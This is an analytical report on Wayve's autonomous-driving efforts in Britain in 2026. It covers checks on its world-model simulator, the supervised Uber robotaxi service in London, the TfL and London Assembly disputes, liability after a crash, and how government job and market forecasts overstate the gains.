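Small errors in generated video can build up as a scene goes on, until a bus changes length or a lane disappears. The video may also look right but respond wrongly to the car's actions, for instance by showing the car stop too quickly when it brakes hard on a wet road. *ZYT-World* (2026), a paper on a rival model, compares several systems, though not GAIA-3. It lists GAIA-2 as covering five cameras and generating a whole clip at a time. Wayve's cars have seven or eight cameras, and a test in which the software reacts from moment to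 moment needs a model that can respond in smaller steps. The ZYT-World model generates four frames a second for seven cameras on two graphics processors, while Wayve's network processes its sensor data ten times a second.

The simulator and the driving software may share blind spots. If Wayve trains both on recordings from its own fleet and neither has seen many horses, the simulator may draw unrealistic horses and the driving software may appear to handle them well. GAIA-2 can even take instructions in the form of the driving model's internal representations, so the test scenes might lack details that the model ignores. Wayve also trains the driving software on generated video, so it needs to keep the test scenes separate, or the software could learn the simulator's quirks instead of how to drive.

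### Checking the simulator against real driving

One simple check is to give the model the start of a recorded drive and compare its continuation with what happened next. This check is limited because the recording shows only one of several things that could have happened. A driver who slowed behind a cyclist might have overtaken just as safely. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against penalising a model for failing to reproduce the recorded path when other futures were safe. It also recommends reporting rare events separately, since a good average on ordinary city streets could hide poor results in the cases that cause crashes.

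A stronger check puts the driving software in control. In *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for driving world models, the software receives the generated video and chooses an action. The simulator then updates the car's position, and the world model generates the next frame. This continues until the car finishes its route, hits something or leaves the road. Because each action changes what comes next, the test can expose errors that build up over time. But if the car crashes, the software may have driven badly or the world model may have generated an impossible scene.

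*Drive&Gen* (2025) addresses this by evaluating an end-to-end driving model and a video generator together. Comparing the driving model's plans on real video and on a generated equivalent is more useful than asking whether the generated video looks convincing to a person. If the plans differ, the generator has probably changed something that matters for driving, even if a person cannot see it. If they agree, the video is realistic enough for that driving model, though perhaps not for the next version.

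The most persuasive check compares results in the simulator with results on the road. The Chinese carmaker Xiaomi did this in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (November 2026). Its engineers tested six versions of their driving software in a simulator built on a world model and in real vehicles. For two faults, dangerous lane changes and braking too late, the simulator ranked the six versions in the same order as the real tests. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, where −1 or 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. They are negative presumably because one scale counts good driving and the other counts faults.

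This is encouraging evidence of the kind Wayve would need, but six versions are very few. By a standard calculation, the true strength of the first correlation could lie between about 0.24 and 0.99, and the second between about 0.09 and 0.98. All six versions came from the same company, so the result may not hold for software that drives differently. A simulator could also rank all six versions correctly while showing only one crash for every ten on the road. The ranking would help an engineer choose which version to release, but the simulator's crash rates could badly mislead an official deciding whether any of them is safe enough.

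Wayve has reported that GAIA-3 matches real driving more closely in the company's own tests, and it is working with Warwick on a simulation project called DriveSafeSim, according to EVMagz. Regulators have no agreed way to judge such results. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to evaluate a world model for safety-critical use.

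British assessors could still set their own demanding test of Wayve's simulator. Before track and road tests, they could ask Wayve to use it to predict where its car would brake, how much space it would leave and which situations would cause trouble. They could choose the situations and keep them secret until the predictions were due, so that engineers could not adjust the simulator to fit. The results would show how well the simulator's predictions hold in situations Wayve did not choose, though they would not establish a fatal crash rate. Assessors could then decide how much weight to give, in the safety case, to Wayve's thousands of simulated scenes that its car completed without problems.

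## The first London service and the dispute over who decides, August to December 2026

The memorandum's first aim was to move gradually from tests and pilots to commercial passenger services. Less than four months after signing it, Wayve was carrying paying passengers in London, though with a driver in every car. By mid-November, no company had permission to carry Londoners without a driver.

The memorandum probably had little effect on the launch. Wayve and Uber were already planning a London service before May, and TfL, which issued the licences, answers to the mayor, not the business department.

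### Fifteen licensed minicabs

TfL granted private hire licences to some of Wayve's electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es in early August, after inspecting them. In April it had warned that no current autonomous vehicle met its licensing standards, as Stonham (2026) reported in *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*.

The private hire operator that takes the booking, the driver and the vehicle must all hold licences from the same authority, a rule the trade calls the "triple lock", as Business Motoring explained in *TfL grants Wayve and Uber Private Hire Vehicle licences*. Much of this system depends on vetting the driver. TfL checks drivers' medical fitness and criminal records, and can take away the licence of someone who drives dangerously or mistreats a passenger. TfL has nobody to vet if the driver's seat is empty, so it licensed Wayve's cars as ordinary minicabs,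 and the person at the wheel is responsible for the car even while the software is driving.

The limit of 15 cars puzzled the taxi trade, because TfL has no general power to cap the number of private hire cars and has asked the government for one. TaxiPoint asked whether this was a special arrangement or the first time TfL had limited a private hire fleet, and expected campaigners to demand a trial cap on other minicabs. The fleet may have been smaller than the limit, since Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12 cars at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. Uber's head of product had told AFP to expect "dozens", which was more than TfL had approved.

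Passengers cannot ask for a Wayve car, but those who book an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may be offered one at the usual fare, and can switch to an ordinary car before it arrives. According to Wayve (2026), the cars go anywhere in London except the airports. Apart from the driving, most of the trip already works as it would in a driverless service. Passengers unlock the doors and start the trip from their phones, and a screen shows the car's planned path. According to Antena 3's Romanian report *Robotaxi a început să circule la Londra*, the driver does not chat, so that customers get used to travelling this way.

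The service is also tiny. If each of 15 cars completed 15 rides a day, the fleet would have completed about 21,000 rides between 3 September and 5 December. Waymo completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week in America, according to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026). At that rate, Waymo would match the fleet's total in about seven hours.

### Why Wayve did not use the new permit

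The driver was there for both legal and technical reasons, although Popa (2026), in *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May*, called the reason "legal rather than technical". Wayve chose a private hire licence, which requires a driver, and its technology was not ready to do without one. Kaity Fischer, a Wayve vice-president, told Sky News that the cars could not yet travel without a driver, according to Știrile ProTV's *Primul test al taxiurilor autonome din Londra*.

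Alex Kendall described the Mach-Es as development vehicles and said Wayve planned to offer driverless rides in future Nissan models, according to The Business Times' *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London*. Officials approve the vehicle along with its software, so Wayve would also have gone through a long assessment for cars it means to replace.

Wayve could have applied for a permit to run the same service with safety drivers. But applications had opened only on 22 May, and the company would have needed TfL's consent before TfL had explained how it would decide. Uber and TfL already knew private hire licensing, and using it got the cars into service by September.

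#### Whose fault is the delay?

When the pilots promised for spring 2026 did not appear, anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL was to blame because it had not produced the guidelines companies needed. Kersley interviewed current and former TfL staff and found a more complicated story, involving conflict within TfL, the limits of the technology and the Green Party's struggle for power at City Hall.

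TfL answered in late August that no operator had finished the first stage, with the national Vehicle Certification Agency, or applied for a DVSA permit or TfL's consent. According to a Turkish news report, *Londra'da sürücüsüz taksiler için düzenleyici engeller gecikmeye yol açıyor*, TfL's director of strategy, Christina Calderato, said TfL was in no hurry to publish its guidance because there was a lot of work to do behind the scenes.

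TfL plays no part in the national vehicle assessment, so the lack of TfL guidance cannot be the direct reason that no company had finished one. It may still have slowed companies down, since they would hesitate to pay for an assessment without knowing what TfL would require next. Lyft, which plans to bring Baidu's cars to London, told AFP that it was waiting for the guidance. TfL said in early September that the guidance would come "shortly", but it had not appeared by mid-November.

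techUK, the technology industry's trade association, gave a different account in July, writing that pilot applications were "now under consideration" and awaiting TfL's approval. TfL's account is more reliable, because the DVSA has to ask TfL for London's consent. Perhaps techUK meant the early talks companies hold with officials before they apply.

| Companies | Cars in London | Carrying the public? | Date for driverless rides |
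|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve and Uber | Up to 15, licensed as minicabs | Yes, with a safety driver | None given |
| Waymo | About 100, on test | No | First 2026, now 2027 |
| Baidu and Lyft's Freenow | About 24, on test in Brent | No | 2027 |

The figure of 100 Waymo cars comes from a July report, *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*. Waymo had hoped to open a full service in September, and in October was still aiming for the end of the year. By 18 November, Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026) put the launch in 2027 at the earliest, because driverless services in London had neither a DVSA permit nor TfL guidelines. Uber and Wayve expect to keep drivers in their cars for six months to a year after their launch, until between March and September 2027.

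### What passengers and reporters saw

Several early accounts of the service describe the driver taking over. One reporter's car had handled traffic lights, roadworks and a cyclist who waved it through a mini roundabout. Then, on a narrow side street, the rear doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded and the driver took control for a few seconds. Wayve later said that the driver had chosen to step in and that it was confident the software would have managed alone, according to Eastern Eye's *Uber's robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride*.

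Rowland Manthorpe of Sky News had a more worrying ride, in which his car met two street protests. It tried to turn right into a closed road while other vehicles went around the obstruction, and the driver intervened. He said this had shaken his confidence in the cars, but he also saw the same car respond well to mounted police and the scene of a bus crash.

In Whitehall, a Wayve car stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of the road, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue, until the driver steered around it. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London* repeats this account from the magazine Autocar. In *Robo-taxis take to London streets*, a cab driver told Clark about seeing a self-driving car go the wrong way up Haymarket during earlier tests. Nobody has confirmed this, and a cab driver has an obvious reason to notice a competitor's mistakes.

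These anecdotes cannot show how often the cars go wrong, because reporters are much more likely to describe a ride on which something happened. Wayve and Uber do not appear to have published how many rides they have given, how often drivers took over or whether there were any collisions. The reporting duties for permit holders do not apply to this service.

A count of interventions would also need explaining, because a cautious driver who takes over whenever a van door moves would make the software look worse than a relaxed driver would. The number of interventions that prevented a collision is more useful, and engineers can estimate it by replaying the recorded scenes in a simulator without the driver's help. An outsider would have to trust Wayve's simulator, and Wayve's confidence about the van rests on a judgement of this kind. TfL could ask for the recordings and estimates as a condition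 of renewing the cars' licences next August, or Wayve could supply them under its promise in the memorandum to share insights.

### Who pays after a crash

Tech Digest's *Wayve and Uber secure TfL approval for supervised ‘robotaxi rides’ in London* (2026) reported that when TfL issued the licences, Matthew Wright of the GMB union, which represents thousands of London's private hire drivers, asked who would be accountable for accidents. The question has no settled answer.

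The licensed driver is fairly clearly responsible for traffic offences. If the software drives through a red light, the driver should have stopped it and can expect the penalty. Responsibility for compensating an injured passenger is less clear. If the sharp braking behind the van had thrown a passenger forward and broken her wrist, she could have claimed for the driver's negligence only if a careful safety driver would have prevented the injury. That seems unlikely, because the driver had perhaps half a second to overrule the software's braking.

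She could instead claim against Wayve for carelessness in developing or releasing the software. She could also claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers defective products and does not require proof of carelessness. She would still have to show that the car was defective, and it might have been right to brake hard for a van door. Wayve would hold most of the evidence, and her lawyers would need an expert who could interpret a neural network's behaviour.

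If the car had been driverless, she could simply have claimed from the insurer under the 2018 Act. Having a person in the front seat makes her safer but may weaken her claim.

If the software makes a mistake and the driver reacts slowly, the driver might take the blame for a fault in the software, after hours of watching a car that rarely needed help. Motor insurance would normally cover the injured person's claim once they had proved the driver negligent, but it would not protect the driver's licence or record. British courts do not appear to have ruled on a crash of this kind. Wayve and Uber could remove much of the uncertainty by promising to compensate anyone their software injures and to support drivers who were paying proper attention.

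### The London Assembly's inquiry

The London Assembly is the elected body that scrutinises the mayor. Its Transport Committee published its report on driverless taxis on 12 October, according to the Assembly's *DfT v TfL* (2026). The committee had questioned companies, drivers, TfL, the Department for Transport, and experts from San Francisco and Oslo. It can make recommendations but cannot grant or refuse consent.

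The committee's chair, Caroline Russell, had already said in August that, because of unanswered questions about protecting passengers, the committee would not expect TfL to consent to fully driverless services "at this stage", according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The October report mainly covered what TfL should examine before giving any consent.

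#### Road danger and the American record

The London Assembly Transport Committee heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres. It doubted that safety results from American cities would apply to London's more complex roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, questioned the companies' safety claims.

techUK replied that the committee had not taken full account of "the proven nature of this technology". Most of the proof comes from Waymo. The company reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers have, over 249 million miles, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, over 220 million. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in July using 50 million of Waymo's miles in four cities, and Antena 3 presented the result as independent confirmation.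 The committee was right to ask whether the record would carry over to London, but the record itself is hard to dismiss as marketing.

But a TfL official deciding on a Wayve application would learn little from Waymo's injury rate in Phoenix, because Wayve's cars use a different design and have no comparable record of driverless travel. techUK also told the committee that companies had tested in London since 2017 without a serious incident, but those tests used safety drivers.

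The committee had more reason for caution a month after the report, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into a construction zone, and another had tried to get past a rolling blockade by the highway patrol. Waymo then suspended motorway driving across the United States. It had already recalled 3,900 cars in June because a fault could send them into closed construction zones.

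A low average injury rate can hide mistakes like these, which matter in a city with as many roadworks as London. The closed road on Manthorpe's journey suggests that Wayve's software may have trouble with temporary closures too, although one ride is very little evidence.

Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander met Waymo on a visit to the United States that month and discussed its London trials. The Department for Transport said the pilot scheme would keep safety and the effects on local streets and jobs central to the trials, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*.

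The department and techUK both cite a figure that human error contributes to 88% of collisions. Self-driving cars would not necessarily prevent that many. They eliminate drunk and distracted driving, but their software makes its own errors, and many collisions have more than one cause.

#### A higher standard for London?

According to techUK, the committee wants London to depart from the national standard of a careful and competent driver. The committee said the public wants more reassurance about driverless cars than about human drivers. A YouGov survey for its inquiry found that 42% of Londoners opposed introducing the cars, with concerns including road danger and technical failure, according to the London Assembly. More than 100,000 people had joined Uber's list of those interested in a ride, but people who join such a list are not typical of Londoners.

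techUK answered that the national standard is already higher than the average driver's, that ministers had recently considered and rejected a stricter one, and that a separate London standard would halt investment without making anyone safer. The last claim goes too far, because a stricter standard could prevent some crashes. But techUK has a good practical argument. Even the national standard has no number attached, and TfL has no test centre in which to measure a higher one. TfL could more easily ask for evidence from London itself, such as how the cars behave around bus lanes, school streets and roadworks while a safety driver is still on board.

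#### Congestion

Thomas Ableman, a former director of strategy at TfL, told the committee that people kept asking whether the cars were safe and so neglected to ask "whether they are useful". GB News' *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* reported his argument that London, rather than the companies, should decide what the cars are for. The committee worried that the cars could delay buses, block junctions and add pollution outside schools.

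Fifteen cars will not noticeably add to traffic in a city with more than 100,000 private hire vehicles. The concern is that thousands might, because they have no drivers to pay and can circulate cheaply between fares. Traffic might barely change if they replaced existing minicabs, but it would grow if they drew people from buses or if low fares encouraged new trips. An opinion piece LabourList published in July, *‘Driverless technology has to serve the public interest’* (2026), called the companies' answers about how many extra vehicles to expect, and when, "confused and contradictory". It argued that slower buses lose passengers, which leads to cuts that hurt older and poorer Londoners most.

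Wayve told Autocar that it expected people to share its fleet more actively and that the cars would plan routes more efficiently. Sharing one fleet among many customers would reduce the number of parked cars, but it would reduce traffic only if strangers travelled together or people gave up driving themselves. The London service offers private rides.

Mayor Sadiq Khan called in November for a cap on the number of driverless taxis, and said that London should avoid a "big bang without proper regulation in place". He may already be able to limit numbers through TfL. A company needs fresh consent to add vehicles to its permit, so TfL could keep each driverless fleet small, which it normally cannot do with minicabs. But it cannot set an overall limit and divide it between companies, so it would have to justify each refusal separately.

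#### Passengers who need help

The cars on trial in London cannot take someone who travels in a wheelchair, and the committee noted that a driverless service would also have no driver to help older and disabled passengers get in. techUK agreed that companies should design services with disabled people, and said this was already happening. Roads minister Simon Lightwood had promised in May that the technology would open up independent travel for disabled people.

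That promise is realistic for some disabled people. A blind person who can walk to the kerb might value being able to book a car at any hour without relying on a driver's goodwill, but a Mach-E is no help to someone who cannot leave their wheelchair. London's black cabs have to be accessible, which adds to their cost. Assembly member Hina Bokhari said that some operators abroad offered free rides to wheelchair users, and warned that this could be a "massive threat" to the black cab trade, according to TaxiPoint. Wheelchair users could end up worse off if black cabs disappeared and the free rides later ended.

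The committee was also unconvinced by the companies' plans for passengers who are assaulted, are coerced or have a medical emergency. The permit scheme requires a way for passengers to reach staff, but someone having a stroke may be unable to use it, and a girl put into a car by an older man may be too frightened to. A good driver might notice that either passenger needed help. techUK's reply did not address this part of the report. Russell had given the same concern in August as the reason for not expecting consent.

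The committee heard evidence of "disjointed interactions" between emergency services and driverless cars. A human driver may break a rule to help, for instance by mounting the kerb to let an ambulance through, and developers have to decide when a driverless car should do the same. The committee wants TfL to insist on clear plans for such situations. This requirement would overlap with the DVSA's checks, but it would give London's emergency services a second chance to raise a problem the DVSA had missed.

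#### Drivers' jobs

Private hire drivers told the committee they were desperately worried about their livelihoods, and unions have protested outside the London offices of Wayve and Waymo. More than 120,000 people drive minicabs and black cabs in London, according to LabourList. The committee wants TfL to seek a fair, funded transition for drivers. Khan has referred the question to a taskforce on AI and jobs, chaired by Martha Lane Fox, according to TaxiPoint.

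techUK expects driverless and human-driven services to operate side by side for years, and new jobs to appear in manufacturing, fleet maintenance and AI. Alexander likewise said at the September launch that taxi and private hire drivers would have an important role "for many years to come". Neither reply offers much to a 45-year-old minicab driver with a loan on a car, who is unlikely to become an AI engineer. Danny O'Gorman, who runs Freenow in Britain, made a more relevant suggestion. Freenow plans a depot for its driverless cars and may employ some displaced drivers there, in servicing or remote operations. O'Gorman also pointed out that two-thirds of black-cab drivers are over 50, so many will retire anyway. That may soften the effect on black cabs, but it does not help younger minicab drivers.

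### Should London license driverless taxis?

The committee's most far-reaching proposal is for the government to let TfL license and regulate driverless services. At present TfL can only accept or refuse each application, and must rely on the DVSA to act if it later regrets its decision. Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, warned in April that stronger powers in Whitehall risked "cutting across" those already devolved to London, according to OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*.

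techUK countered that London already has control over "the questions that are properly local". If London set its own rules, other cities would copy it, and companies would face a different regime in each place. The Department for Transport had made its own case for national permits in June, and in May it had described local consent as the way to make services reflect local priorities.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. techUK's strongest point is that it would be wasteful for London, Leeds and Glasgow each to investigate whether the same software can recognise a cyclist. The committee is more persuasive on how the service runs, such as where cars wait, how many there are and what happens to a passenger in trouble. Ministers could leave vehicle approval with the national agencies and let TfL license the operator, much as it licenses Uber now. Companies would still face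 some local variation, but minicab firms have long dealt with that. The difficult cases would involve both the vehicle and the service, such as a car that drives safely but keeps stopping in a bus lane.

London's officials also have reasons to be cautious about seeking a licensing power. They would have to pay for inspectors and lawyers, and they would bear responsibility when something went wrong. Under the present system, TfL can refuse a service it dislikes, while the national agencies are responsible for the safety of the services it accepts.

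### When the local authority has doubts

In the memorandum, the business department promised to work with "supportive local authorities" on further deployments. Whether TfL counts as one matters because Wayve has its headquarters and its only paid British service in London.

TfL has licensed Wayve's cars and is talking to several companies about driverless services, but it has been slow with the guidance, and its chairman, Mayor Sadiq Khan, wants a cap. He said in December 2025 that consent would depend on whether an application supported his transport strategy, which favours walking, cycling and public transport. Any taxi company would find it hard to show that support. There were doubts in national government too. In July, according to LabourList, a Financial Times source suggested that Andy Burnham's incoming team wanted to slow the plans down, and asked, "What’s the point and who’s it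 for?" But by September the new business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was calling Wayve's launch a "hugely exciting milestone", according to The Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London’s 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026).

The promise, read strictly, gives Wayve little help in London. The department can turn to a more willing council, and Wayve could run its first driverless pilot in a smaller city. That would respect local choice but leave the company without its largest British market. If officials instead treat TfL as supportive because it licensed 15 minicabs, their work could easily become lobbying. So far there is no public sign that the department has approached TfL on Wayve's behalf.

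Officials would help more by encouraging Wayve to give TfL its records of interventions, near misses and blocked roads from the present service than by asking for a quicker decision. They could also pay for an independent review of those records. This would give TfL the London evidence about the applicant that the committee found lacking. TfL must in any case answer a formal request within six weeks, so it cannot postpone a decision indefinitely.

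The kind of service may matter as much as the evidence. On 3 December the London Assembly asked Khan and TfL to research a model led by public transport, according to its *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026). Witnesses and politicians had repeatedly mentioned Oslo, where the authorities are buying driverless services that connect with public transport in areas that need them. Wayve sells software for other companies' vehicles, so its software could in principle drive a shared minibus that takes people in outer London to the nearest station. A council might well support such a service even if it would refuse another fleet of private taxis.

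## Jobs, factories and exports, May to December 2026

Wayve's London service still employs a driver for every car. The new jobs that ministers hope for would be in software companies and factories. In its May press release, the UK government linked the memorandum to an ambition for Britain to be "a global hub for automated vehicle manufacturing". Ministers and officials often cite two forecasts for 2035, £42 billion and 38,000 jobs. Both come from a single study, which does not support everything ministers have said about them.

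### Where the £42 billion comes from

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles commissioned the study, *Market Forecast For Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, from Connected Places Catapult, a state-backed innovation centre. The Catapult worked on it with the consultancies Element Energy and Cambridge Econometrics from February 2019 to February 2020, just before the pandemic.

The exact figure, £41.7 billion at 2019 prices, is what British buyers would spend in 2035 on new cars, vans, lorries and buses that can do all the driving for at least part of a journey. It covers the full price of each vehicle. In the study's central case, 1.36 million of these vehicles are sold that year at an average of about £30,700 each, of which only about £4,700 would pay for self-driving technology. People would probably have spent most of the £42 billion on ordinary vehicles anyway.

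A lot of it would also go abroad. The central case has £21.9 billion of the vehicles coming from other countries in 2035, while British factories export £10.9 billion of theirs. (The study also says it assumes that imports meet 42% of demand, which does not match these totals.)

Gross value added is a better guide to what an industry contributes. It is the value of what firms produce minus what they buy from other firms, so a factory that turns £20,000 of parts into a £27,000 car adds £7,000. On this measure, Connected Places Catapult expects British firms to add £6.3 billion in 2035 by building the vehicles and £2.7 billion by making the self-driving technology. It counts only the £2.7 billion as extra, because the new vehicles would replace ordinary ones on the production line. The technology firms' suppliers would add another £1.2 billion.

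Officials have described the £42 billion less and less accurately over time. *CAM 2025*, the government's 2022 policy paper on self-driving vehicles, correctly called it the possible size of the British market. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* page applies it to "an industry". In June 2025, when Wayve and Uber announced their London plans, Heidi Alexander said the pilots would "create 38,000 jobs and add £42bn to our economy", according to *Wayve and Uber to launch Level 4 autonomy trials in the UK* (Moran, 2025). She presented a year's sales as an addition to the economy, and the figure is about 15 times the study's £2.7 billion for that addition, or 11 times if suppliers are included.

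### What the 38,000 jobs leave out

Of the 38,000 jobs, 23,400 would be in firms that make self-driving technology and 14,600 among their suppliers. About 80% of the 23,400 would be in software, which leaves fewer than 5,000 making hardware such as sensors. The study forecasts another 49,000 jobs building the vehicles but leaves them out of the total because they would replace existing jobs in car factories.

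The researchers did not deduct lost driving jobs from their estimates. They call the technology jobs "net additional", by which they mean only that making a new component does not take work from someone making an old one. The estimates explicitly exclude any fall in demand for ordinary taxis or motor insurance. They also leave out new jobs in running driverless services, such as cleaning the cars or helping passengers remotely.

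Lost driving jobs could easily cancel out the 38,000 new jobs. Britain has about 417,000 taxi and private hire drivers, according to JawaPos' *Robotaxi Mulai Mengaspal, Inggris Didesak Pajaki Mobil Otonom* (2026), an Indonesian report of a Guardian story. If one in eleven of them lost their work, there would be no net gain. The figures come from the Centre for British Progress, a think tank that favours economic growth, which expects self-driving vehicles to make most of these jobs unnecessary eventually. That may take much longer than the nine years to 2035. But few of the drivers who lose work would get the new jobs, since more than 90% of the software jobs would be professional, technical or skilled.

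### How the forecast has held up

The forecast depends heavily on how quickly people buy the vehicles and how much of the technology British firms make.

| Case for 2035 | Main assumption | Direct technology jobs | Value added by technology firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14% of new British vehicles can drive themselves | 8,000 | £0.9 billion |
| Central | 40% of new British cars can | 23,400 | £2.7 billion |
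| High | 72% of new British cars can | 53,800 | £6.3 billion |
| Central, with a stronger British industry | Firms import less and export more | 34,300 | £3.6 billion |
| Central, with North America ahead | British and European buyers take up the technology more slowly | 11,400 | £1.3 billion |

Sales are already behind the central case, which projected that British buyers would spend £1.5 billion on self-driving vehicles in 2025, rising to £11.2 billion by 2030. The official list of self-driving vehicles was still empty in May 2026, so nobody could buy a car that was legally allowed to drive itself.

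The study also assumed that Britain and the rest of Europe would lead the world, with 58% of global sales by value in 2035. So far the United States is well ahead in driverless taxis, with Waymo providing half a million paid rides a week. The study's scenario in which North America leads therefore looks closer to events than its central scenario, and that scenario has fewer than half as many technology jobs. But taxis are only part of the market, and private cars could still develop differently.

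The researchers expected lighter rules than the European Union's to attract investors to Britain. But in October 2026 companies were still waiting for much of the detailed regulation, and the government planned to hold the remaining consultation around the turn of the year, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. A carmaker deciding where to fit self-driving systems might reasonably wait for the result.

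### Why techUK's figure is so much smaller

In its October reply to the London Assembly, techUK cited research that automated passenger services, such as driverless taxis and buses, could generate £2.1 billion of gross value added by 2050. The government's figure for 2035 is 20 times as large, but it measures sales rather than value added and includes private cars.

techUK did not name the research, but it was probably a study of automated ride-hailing by the consultancies Steer and Fourth Economy. Steer's summary forecasts a fleet of 73,000 vehicles by 2050, £5.4 billion of output, £2.4 billion of GDP and 52,000 jobs in manufacturing and operations. The client was the Chamber of Progress, an American lobby group for technology companies.

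The currency of these figures is unclear. Steer gives them in pounds, while Moran (2026), in *Autonomous vehicle deployment could boost UK economy, says US trade group*, gives the £5.4 billion figure in dollars. The Chamber of Progress announced that figure in euros and called it an addition to GDP, although Steer calls it output. If the original figures were in euros, the GDP figure would be €2.4 billion, or £2.1 billion at about 87p to the euro, which matches techUK's number.

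| Figure | What it measures | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| £41.7 billion | A year's sales, including the whole vehicle | Self-driving cars, vans, lorries and buses | 2035 |
| £2.7 billion | A year's value added by technology firms | Technology for the same vehicles | 2035 |
| £2.1 billion | Value added | Automated passenger services | "by 2050" |

The £2.7 billion is the fairest of the government study's figures to compare with techUK's, and using it removes most of the gap. The comparison is still rough, because the government study counts making the technology but not running the services, while Steer's counts both. Adding the two together would therefore count some work twice. The phrase "by 2050" is also ambiguous. If it means a total built up since 2026, the average would be less than £90 million a year.

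Steer's figure of 52,000 jobs has the same problem with lost driving work. If each of the 73,000 vehicles replaced only one driver, more people would lose jobs than gain them. Fewer drivers would lose work if many passengers would not otherwise have taken a taxi, and more would if each car worked both day and night shifts.

The SMMT, the car industry's trade body, has published a much bigger forecast of £66 billion a year in economic benefits by 2040 and 342,000 additional jobs. It covers the whole economy, and only 12,250 of the jobs would be in car manufacturing, according to Just Auto.

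### Who makes a car that Wayve drives

A robotaxi service that uses Wayve's software also needs someone to build the vehicles, make the sensors, supply the computers and run the fleet. Wayve mainly develops the software, so other companies will decide where most of the other work happens.

#### Software

Britain is most likely to gain from software. Wayve is based in London, and the government study forecasts that Britain will import less than 10% of its self-driving software. The study also assumes that software supports at least three times as many jobs as vehicle building for each pound of output.

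The study may underestimate exports. It assumes that British firms will supply about 0.5% of world demand for this software, worth roughly £220 million in 2035. If Wayve alone won 2% of that market, it would earn nearly £880 million, four times the study's estimate for the whole country. That revenue would count as British exports only if foreign carmakers paid it to Wayve's British company.

The supervised system that Wayve plans to sell for private cars from 2027 does not count towards the £42 billion market that ministers quote, because the study excludes software that a driver has to watch constantly. Wayve could therefore create British jobs and exports for several years without adding to that figure.

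#### Vehicles

Wayve's current London cars are Ford Mustang Mach-Es, which are built in Mexico, so they create no assembly work in Britain. Future cars depend on carmakers such as Nissan and Mercedes-Benz, which have both invested in Wayve.

Nissan is Wayve's clearest link to a British factory, because it has agreed to use Wayve's software in its driver assistance system and builds cars in Sunderland. But Nissan can use the same software in every country where it has a plant, so Sunderland would benefit only if Nissan fitted the system to cars made there. Even then, the work might do more to protect existing jobs than to create new ones.

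Mercedes-Benz does not build cars in Britain, so if it sells cars with Wayve's software, Britain would gain software jobs and perhaps export income, but not assembly jobs.

#### Sensors

Wayve designs its software to work with different makes of camera, radar and lidar, so carmakers can choose their own suppliers. The government study forecasts that Britain will import much of this hardware, because British labour is expensive and other countries already have large electronics industries. Sensors and related mapping hardware account for about 78% of the study's forecast imports of self-driving technology. The memorandum's promise to support British suppliers would be hardest to keep for this hardware, though a small firm could still succeed with a specialised part.

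#### Computers

Each Wayve car needs an onboard computer, and Wayve trains its network on far more powerful computers in data centres. British firms contribute to the onboard computers. Arm, one of Wayve's April investors, designs processor technology in Cambridge and licenses it to chipmakers around the world. But Nvidia and Qualcomm, which sell complete automotive computers, are American.

On 9 November 2026 CoreWeave, an American cloud computing company, announced a multi-year agreement under which Wayve will train its models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Wayve will also use CoreWeave's service to evaluate new versions and run simulations. The announcement does not include the value of the deal or the location of the data centres. If they are in Britain, the country gets some construction and maintenance work, but the fees still go to CoreWeave.

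The government study behind the forecasts counts only technology installed in the vehicle. It assumes that 60% to 95% of software firms' output is value added, based on figures for the established software industry, whose main cost is staff. A company that rents thousands of expensive chips keeps less of each pound it earns. If Wayve is typical, Britain may gain less from each pound of driving software than the study expects.

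#### Fleets

Workers in London will have to charge, clean and repair the city's robotaxis, regardless of who wrote the software. Uber, an American company, is to run the fleet, so it would employ these workers or choose the contractors. Remote staff are less tied to London because one control room could serve several places.

Britain's gains from Wayve will therefore probably be mostly in software and local services. The manufacturing hub mentioned in the press release would depend on decisions by carmakers and parts suppliers, and none of these companies signed the memorandum.

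### Public money under two prime ministers

In June 2026, less than a month after the signing with Wayve, Peter Kyle said the government would take larger stakes in fast-growing technology firms and accept more risk with taxpayers' money. "I want us to be aggressively ambitious," he told The Sunday Times, according to *Peter Kyle vows state will take bigger stakes* (Koopman, 2026). He also wanted the government to be an active partner in the firms it backed. Ministers were frustrated that promising British companies so often grew or listed abroad, as Arm did when it listed in New York.

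The British Business Bank's £25 million had bought only about 0.4% of Wayve at February's valuation. A 5% stake would have cost about £315 million and given taxpayers a larger share of any profits or losses. But even a 5% shareholder could not make Nissan fit the software in Sunderland, so a larger stake would be more useful for keeping Wayve's headquarters in London than for securing factories.

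Kyle had little time to act on the pledge, because he left the government in July, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Kyle's successor, Jonathan Reynolds, has praised Wayve's taxi service, but his praise does not commit the department to the memorandum's industrial aims. Blair McDougall, who answered Parliament's questions about Wayve in March, was still speaking for the department in August, as industry minister.

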